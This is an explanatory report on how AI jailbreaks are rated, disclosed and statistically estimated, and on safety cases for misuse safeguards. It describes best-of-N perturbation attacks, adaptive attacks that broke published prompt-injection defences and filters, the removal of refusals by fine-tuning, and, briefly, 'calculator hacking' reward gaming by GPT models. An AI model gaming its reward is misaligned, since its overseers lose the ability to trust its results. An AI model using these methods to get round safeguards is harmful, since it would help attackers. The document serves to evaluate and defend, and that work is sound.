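Blocked requests can also lower a model's benchmark scores, mostly in subjects the classifiers monitor. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when testers counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only to 74.92%, but its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, moving it from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it, for a combined 22.0%. If the combined figure weights every task equally, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

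### Four axes and five levels

In its post of 30 June, Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the margin, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. A few days later it published a draft of a more precise scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Mitchell (2026) reported the scale on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Assessors use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

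| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (G) | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools do as much | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth (B) | On how many targets and tasks does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization (W) | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
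| Discoverability (D) | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The total determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical):

provisional level = 0 if G = 0; otherwise, the level for G + B + W + D

The final level can be higher than this but never lower. Assessors might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

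Adding the scores makes sense if expected harm is roughly the product of four quantities and each score works like the logarithm of one of them. The quantities are the extra damage per attack, the number of targets, the chance that someone who has the technique can use it, and the chance that someone gets it. One more point on any axis then multiplies the harm by a similar factor, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", with each level several times more serious than the one before. The rule about zero gain is needed because a technique that everyone knows and anyone can use would otherwise score points even if it unlocked nothing new.

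Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. A secret technique that greatly helps experts with a few tasks could get the same total as a public one that gives modest help with many. The two techniques call for different responses, so the four separate scores are more useful to a developer than the level.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Capability gain depends on what else is available when the assessors score it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of Java programs use for logging. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

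If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell in that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would be well above zero. If the jailbreak helped find only this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. But assessors could still raise the level, because Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that justifies raising it.

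If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain would be zero and the scoring would stop there, even though the model did the same thing in both cases. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws. Log4Shell's CVSS base score was 10 out of 10 in 2021 and still is, because that score describes the flaw itself.

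A CJS level measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's options, not how well the safeguards held. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would have a capability gain of zero and rate CJS-0, even though the safeguards had let through something they were set to block. A jailbreak's rating can also fall without any work by the developer, as soon as another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would make the rating a misleading measure of whether a company's defences were improving.

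### Other scales, and who does the scoring

CNAS had proposed four axes of its own a few days before Anthropic. Three of them (universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain the jailbreak) largely overlap with the CJS scale. The fourth, which does not, is depth, or whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agent task. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, which Anthropic disclosed at launch, took hours to develop for single exchanges and days to extend to agent tasks.

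CNAS would also change who does the scoring. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test them on other companies' models. Trying variants would have addressed the main gap in the evidence about the Amazon finding.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) calls the system "CVSS-style" and says it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes.

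A shared scale makes ratings from different companies easier to compare, but it doesn't settle who should assign them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the CJS scale and want versions of it for other dangerous fields, but they object that developers grade reports about their own products, often by unpublished rules. They add that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. They suggest letting an independent expert hear appeals. Both have a stake in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, the group behind the leaderboard, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to companies.

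### Disputes over disclosure

Someone who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to do so. Both companies' reward programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

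One good reason for secrecy is that criminals could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixes it. But an indefinite confidentiality agreement can stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Google gives a different reason for leaving jailbreaks out, which is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

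After the export controls, Anthropic opened a separate channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding once Anthropic has agreed to the timing, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why cyber reports get these terms and biological ones don't.

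They eventually want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and set a deadline for publication. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends the center reports about AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a private agreement from March 2025 under which member companies share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks.

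On the CJS scale, a jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, which complicates the argument about secrecy. A company can therefore lower a jailbreak's rating by requiring the researchers who found it to keep it confidential. The lower score is fair only as long as nobody else discovers the same technique.

### What one jailbreak can prove

A claim that a model has no jailbreaks covers every possible prompt, so one successful jailbreak refutes it. Anthropic avoided making that claim, and said at launch that full robustness is probably impossible for any model. On 30 June it made the narrower claim that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which neither the Amazon report nor FAR.AI's tests in July disproved.

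Such statements can quickly go out of date. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks had produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol either, but on 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had found one that elicited help with cyberattacks.

The Amazon finding can't show how common jailbreaks are, because calculating a rate requires counting failures as well as successes. The report to the government could have been the same whether the researchers succeeded on their third attempt or after 30,000, although Fable 5 would have been easy to break in the first case and hard in the second. Collecting more public cases would not solve this problem, since people rarely announce failed attempts and non-disclosure agreements keep some successful ones secret.

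A successful test also doesn't show how much harm jailbreaks do. Malicious use is better evidence of that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack plans, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. For those users, a poorly defended model that is capable enough for the task may be more useful than a difficult jailbreak of Fable 5.

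## Estimating rare failures from a limited number of tests

A test that counts every attempt can put an upper limit on the failure rate, even if it finds no failures. The limit is looser than most people expect, and it applies only to inputs like those in the test. The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5 can't provide such a limit because it doesn't count every attempt.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of some population of prompts, and a tester draws n prompts from it independently and at random. The chance that none of them produces a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 / n. After a clean test, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that

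p < 3 / n

If a model goes through n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and FAR.AI used it for its lower bounds on cost. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, but a model that failed at that rate would fail 3,000 times in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures, to make the same claim.

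Benchmarks rarely have more than a few thousand tasks, so they can't distinguish very reliable systems from each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores hide this problem. A system that works 99.999% of the time fails a hundred times less often than one that works 99.9% of the time. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 trials without a failure to show the lower level of reliability and 300,000 to show the higher one.

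Real tests often break the rule's assumptions. If 1,000 prompts are 50 prompts with 20 slight variations each, the trials aren't independent, and the bound could be as loose as 6%. If the grader overlooks a quarter of failures, as FAR.AI's graders did with jailbreaks, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.4%. The rule also assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts people will send.

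OpenAI has checked how well this last assumption holds. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, and the researchers compared these rates with the rates after release. The test could detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies, which is the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 clean trials.

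When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. A test's estimate can therefore miss the real rate by far more than its statistical margin of error, even when the prompts are realistic.

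### Repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and answer it once. An attacker can take advantage of this by asking again. If a request has a probability θ of succeeding on each try, the pass@k formula gives the share of requests that succeed at least once in N independent tries:

ASR@N = average over requests of [1 − (1 − θ)^N]

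where ASR stands for attack success rate. The table applies this to three imaginary models. Each has an average success rate of 0.0001 per try, but the risk is spread differently over the requests.

| Success rate per try | After 1 try | After 100 tries | After 10,000 tries | After 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 for every request | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0002 for half, zero for the rest | 0.01% | 1.0% | 43% | 50% |
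| 0.01 for one in a hundred, zero for the rest | 0.01% | 0.6% | 1% | 1% |

One try per request isn't enough to tell these models apart, and even 100 tries barely separate the first two. After 10,000 tries, the third model looks by far the safest. However, an attacker whose request is one of the few it is weak on needs only about 100 tries on average, compared with 10,000 for any request to the first model.

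Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured curves like these on the leading models of the time. They made small random changes to each of 159 harmful requests until the model gave harmful help or they reached 10,000 tries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the unaltered requests on a single try. With altered versions, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000, compared with 89% within 10,000 for GPT-4o. Altered prompts that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so each success depended largely on chance.

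They found that the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

with a and b fitted separately for each model. A curve fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the final success rate, after 7,200 or 10,000 tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. It consistently guessed too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

The chance that any one request is still unbroken falls exponentially with N. The average across requests falls much more slowly, as a power law, because the easy requests break early and the ones that remain are increasingly hard. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern when models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

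Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After n tries on every request, they can then predict the share still unbroken after a larger number N:

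1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) · (n / N)^α

The number α is small when many requests have success rates close to zero. If α is 0.4 and half the requests are unbroken after 100 tries, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000. When the study used results from 100 tries to predict those at 1,000, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The study also shows that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than another attack on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

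Under a beta distribution, no request has a success rate of exactly zero, so the formula predicts that every request will eventually succeed. That would be wrong for the second and third models in the table, and 100 tries aren't enough to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of one in a million. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates don't follow a clean power law at all. It also suggests that the faster progress others have seen at very large N may only reflect how few requests their test sets contain. Forecasts well beyond the measured range therefore deserve little confidence.

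Repeating a request also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless replies, almost every request will appear to have succeeded after 10,000 tries each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that sending unchanged requests many times appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, compared with 50% when a language model was the grader and about 42% in an informal check by hand. To address this problem, Hughes and colleagues manually reviewed every reply their grader flagged.

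Models can give harmful replies when a request is repeated many times, even if its wording doesn't change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 plain harmful requests from each of five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge scored the replies, so some of the increase may come from harmless replies wrongly marked as harmful.

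### Forecasting the worst request

A company that has tested only a thousand prompts also needs to know how bad the worst of a million different prompts will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) approaches this by measuring each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives information even about prompts that a model has refused every time. A prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour is safer than one with a one-in-a-thousand chance, although an ordinary test would record both as refusals.

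Their forecasts use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. For many distributions, the highest values settle into a pattern that here takes the form

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k come from a line fitted to the ten highest-scoring prompts in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then shrinks −log Q by the same factor. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 works one time in a million, and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. At 10,000 prompts it should fall to 2.67, or about one success in 460 tries, and at 100,000 to 1.78, or one in 60. In this example, a model that looked almost perfectly safe in a test of 100 prompts would have a serious weakness at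 the scale of a real service.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

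The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Such a method can give early warning of a problem, but it isn't precise enough to certify that a risk is below a fixed threshold.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate that directly from the model without generating thousands of replies. But real replies can express the same information in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 replies per prompt and checked them for key terms. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts 75% of the time.

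Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in deployment come from the same population as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adjust to the model. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method normally predicts too many failures, which is the safer error, but can predict too few if a rare and very dangerous type of prompt is absent from the test. If one prompt in 10,000 belongs to such a type, a random test of 1,000 prompts will include none of them about 90% of the time, and the fitted line will then describe only the other prompts. KataGo's ring positions were a weakness of this kind.

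### Events too rare to sample

Importance sampling can estimate much smaller probabilities than ordinary testing can. The tester draws samples from an altered distribution q, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the alteration. If p is the original distribution and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

failure rate = average over samples from q of [h(x) · p(x) / q(x)]

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in 100,000 under p and one in ten under q. Among 1,000 samples from q there will be about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. Dividing their total weight by 1,000 gives about one in 100,000, which is the correct probability under p. With ordinary sampling, 1,000 samples drawn from p would probably include no failures.

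Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with one that never looks for a failing input. They estimated how often random text would make tiny language models, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they checked by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

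Activation extrapolation instead fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal activations and uses it to estimate the probability of the rare event. The better of its two versions splits each recorded activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, and in practice they may not.

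Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is the same difficulty red-teaming faces. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to calculate. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, where both worked, argues for developing methods that can detect a risk of catastrophic behaviour without first finding an input that triggers it.

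*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) continues this line of work on similarly small models. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, nine steps with a 10% chance each make a one-in-a-billion event. The method searches through the model's internal activity because searching for text often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. It was usually more accurate than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation when errors in both directions counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better error for catastrophic risks.

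Other researchers have studied larger models by fixing the prompt and estimating how often the reply will be harmful. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled replies from the altered version, and reweighted them to estimate the original model's rate of harmful replies. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. In their most easily checked tests, this was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. They tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters and no larger, because checking the estimates took so many samples.

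Both methods require the model's weights, and both can miss failures that the altered model doesn't produce. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method, describes how the altered model might use one insulting word far more often but leave another as rare as before. The tester would then mistake the probability of the first word for the probability of any insult.

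An outside tester can't alter a commercial model in this way. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only prompts and replies, and could estimate rare-event probabilities for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from as few as 200 evaluations. They measured how often the models wrote excessively long answers, not how often they gave dangerous help. They also drew their prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

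### Attackers outside the test distribution

All these estimates apply to inputs drawn from some distribution, but an attacker doesn't have to draw from it. Three million clean trials can show that fewer than one ordinary prompt in a million causes a failure. But an attacker needs to find only one prompt that does, and can use the model's replies to get closer to it with each attempt.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance that a model gives a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to the small model Phi-4, changing a few words raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. A deliberate search would probably find larger effects more often.

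Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that static tests can make defences look much more robust than they are. They retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either old attack prompts or general-purpose attacks with little compute. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack most likely to work against each defence and adapted it, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search or human red-teamers.

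| Type of defence | Results of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Over 95% success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; up to 98% against RPO |
| Training on known attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers; 96% against MetaSecAlign; every tested case against StruQ |
| Separate filters | Over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% against PIGuard |
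| Hidden checks | 95% against MELON when the attacker knew how it worked, 76% otherwise; every tested case against Data Sentinel |

Attacks on MetaSecAlign reportedly succeeded 2% of the time on a static benchmark, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. The 2% figure may have been accurate for the attacks in that benchmark.

Random changes by Hughes and colleagues broke a model with Circuit Breakers on 52% of requests after 10,000 tries, whereas an attack trained by reinforcement learning reached 100% on the same benchmark. A curve fitted to the random attack's results would have predicted the second result poorly, because it describes only what happens with more tries of the same method.

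More than 500 people took part in a red-teaming competition, and collectively they succeeded on every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for automated search. However, a group of 500 has more resources than most attackers, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computation because they were testing whether the defences could be broken, not how many resources it would take. They still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

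### Attacks, failed searches and certificates

In the notation of the first section, worst-case robustness W is the lowest score s(x) on any input x in the set S that the adversary can choose. A successful attack gives an upper bound. If testers find an input x* in S, then

W ≤ s(x*)

and no number of successful defences elsewhere can raise W above that. The bound holds until someone changes the system. The attack also puts an upper limit on the cost of breaking it, since anyone who learns the method can do so for at most what the testers spent.

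A failed search puts no bound on W, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place. To get a number from it, they have to assume something about how searchers find weaknesses. For example, red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on Anthropic's second generation of classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If red-teamers find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the rule of three limits that rate to 3 per 1,700 hours, so the next discovery should take at least 570 hours on average. This bound may be wrong, because the rate is unlikely to be constant when red-teamers learn as they go, differ greatly in skill and can borrow newly published techniques.

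A formal certificate works in the opposite direction from an attack. It is a proof that

s(x) ≥ c for every x in S

and therefore that W is at least c, however clever the attacker. The Lipschitz constant L from the law of robustness, which limits how fast a classifier's output can change, gives a simple example. If the output is a distance m from the point where the decision would flip, no change smaller than m/L can flip it. This is useful for images, where an attacker may be limited to small changes in the pixels, but much less so for jailbreaks, which needn't resemble the plain request.

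Some certificates apply to text. In erase-and-check, a filter examines a prompt and every shortened version with up to d tokens removed from the end, and blocks the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the filter recognises a plain harmful request, it must also block that request when an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. The proof covers every possible addition of up to d tokens, including those nobody has invented yet.

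With d at 20, this takes only 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter 20 extra tokens throughout the prompt, the filter has to try removing every combination of up to 20 tokens, which for a prompt of 100 tokens means more than 10^20 checks. The method also blocks more innocent prompts. A question about how to build a bomb calorimeter, a laboratory instrument, looks harmful once its last word is removed. The certificate doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the whole request, as many of the most effective jailbreaks do, or plain requests that the filter fails to recognise as harmful.

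Eshra and colleagues cite other recent work that gives probabilistic guarantees for a specified distribution of prompts or conversations. These guarantees are more rigorous than an ordinary test score, but they only bound how often failures occur under that distribution, so any particular prompt could still cause one. Certifying a chatbot against all jailbreaks would require a formal definition of a harmful answer and a proof that covers every prompt an attacker could write. No existing method comes close to doing this for a leading model, and the theorems about filters show that for some models no efficient prompt filter could provide the guarantee.

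The software around a model is easier to certify than the model itself. If an AI agent's software gives it no way to send email and has no flaw the agent could exploit, no prompt can make the agent send an email. This guarantee doesn't require any analysis of the neural network. It doesn't cover dangerous instructions in a chatbot's answer, because the model needs no special permission to write text.

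## What a safety claim about the worst case requires

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm it might cause, which a red-team result doesn't measure directly. If finding a universal jailbreak takes seven hours of work, that might be ample protection against one kind of misuse but nearly useless against another. A safety case is the argument that leads from test results to a conclusion about harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, "that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". Feakins, Habli and Morgan point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did.

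A developer can argue that the model couldn't help with a dangerous task even without any safeguards. Google DeepMind calls this an inability safety case, and it requires an upper limit on what the model can do. Alternatively, the developer can accept that the model could help and argue that safeguards keep attackers from getting that help. This argument requires a lower limit on the resources a successful attack would take.

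### Measuring what a model can do

Ordinary tests can underestimate a dangerous ability because the model refuses, lacks a tool, or has not been trained on the task. Elicitation means removing such obstacles to find the model's best performance. It matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and millions of dollars' worth of computation, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods. One round of training removed almost all refusals and left general ability intact. Further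 training aimed to make the model as good as possible at hacking and at biology, for which it could use a web browser.

On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat human experts. Publishing only the first score would have badly misrepresented the model's ability. However, even the retrained model fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

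OpenAI's inability argument relied on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, but did worse on the other three and on hacking overall. On four outside biology tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average. If the most dangerous version OpenAI could make was roughly level with o3 or weaker, and o3 was below the threshold, then gpt-oss was probably below it too.

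The weak point is the phrase "that OpenAI could make". Like a failed search for jailbreaks, an unsuccessful elicitation attempt shows what particular people achieved with particular methods. It gives a lower limit on the model's potential, but the safety claim requires an upper limit. The usual remedy is to test with a stronger attacker than the developer expects and leave a margin below the threshold. OpenAI tested with a stronger attacker, but using o3 as the comparison leaves little margin unless o3 itself was well below "High". The claim also has to hold against methods that didn't exist in 2025, because OpenAI can't recall the weights.

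Wallace and colleagues also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk because other open models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. They didn't retrain those other models, which probably made gpt-oss look more advanced by comparison than it was, so the error is on the cautious side. But the total risk can be large even when a release adds little to it, and if every developer compares its model only with the previous release, many small additions can add up to a large one.

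Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No one can argue that such a model is unable to hack, so its safety depends on safeguards.

### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, recommends that companies publish results from both "pre-mitigation" tests, which measure what a model can do without safeguards, and "post-mitigation" tests, which measure what users can get from it with safeguards in place. FAR.AI illustrated this with four older models, using a test of weapons-relevant chemistry knowledge and a set of openly dangerous requests based on the same questions.

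| Model | Correct on the chemistry test | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Claude, Gemini and o1 look similar when judged only by refusals, but a jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker access to more knowledge, so o1 depends more on its safeguards. FAR.AI suggested that o1 might be acceptable as an online service but that OpenAI would need to keep its weights secure.

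The example is only a demonstration. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used questions harmless enough to avoid refusals, and it chose its cut-offs arbitrarily. Knowing chemistry facts is also different from being able to guide someone through making a weapon. A more serious problem is that the last column counts answers to undisguised requests. On FAR.AI's later leaderboard, such requests did not distinguish Gemini 3.1 Pro from the much better defended GPT-5.6 Sol. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore asks companies to test their safeguards under attack.

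When FAR.AI looked at company reports, OpenAI had published both kinds of result for o1. Anthropic had published only the first kind for Claude 3.5, Google only the second for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek neither for R1. FAR.AI also wants government institutes to get access to models without safeguards. Without that access, outsiders can't check a claim that a model lacks a capability, because a low score might come from refusals.

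### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how the second kind of argument could work for an imaginary company whose model is dangerous without safeguards. The argument follows the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is enough. Three of the paper's six authors were at the institute.

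The imaginary company claims that its model won't raise the expected harm from some class of risks above a threshold T, such as a number of deaths per year. Its threat model is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. The company must also argue that helping such novices is the only way the model could push the risk above T. If the model could also greatly help a well-funded criminal group, the argument would fail no matter how well the safeguards stopped novices.

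Experts on the threat then write a set of harmful requests covering the steps a novice would need help with. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The attack is adaptive because the red-teamers can choose the easiest requests first and change their approach after every failure.

Clymer and colleagues devote much of their argument to making sure the testers try hard enough. The company hires contractors who are skilled at getting past safeguards, pays them large bonuses for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors may not own shares in the company. They get at least the resources a novice would have, including other AI models and money to buy jailbreaks on black markets. A public reward programme brings in more testers. The company must not train its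 safeguards on the testers' attacks, except through its normal process for fixing jailbreaks, because the safeguards might then work only against those testers.

The test should cover the system as customers will use it, but some safeguards, such as account bans, are awkward to test that way. Testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts if the company banned them. Instead, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds to their total the time they would have needed to open a new account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the company's identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

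Fixing jailbreaks raises a similar difficulty. The imaginary company updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before any update, but the experts judge that a novice could use no more than three answers a day. During the test, the company therefore also updates its safeguards after every third success.

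The main result is a curve E(r), the time an attacker has to spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered. To turn this into expected harm, Clymer and colleagues use

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that someone who works for time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to work. The company calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model. The difference between them is the harm the model adds, which must stay below T.

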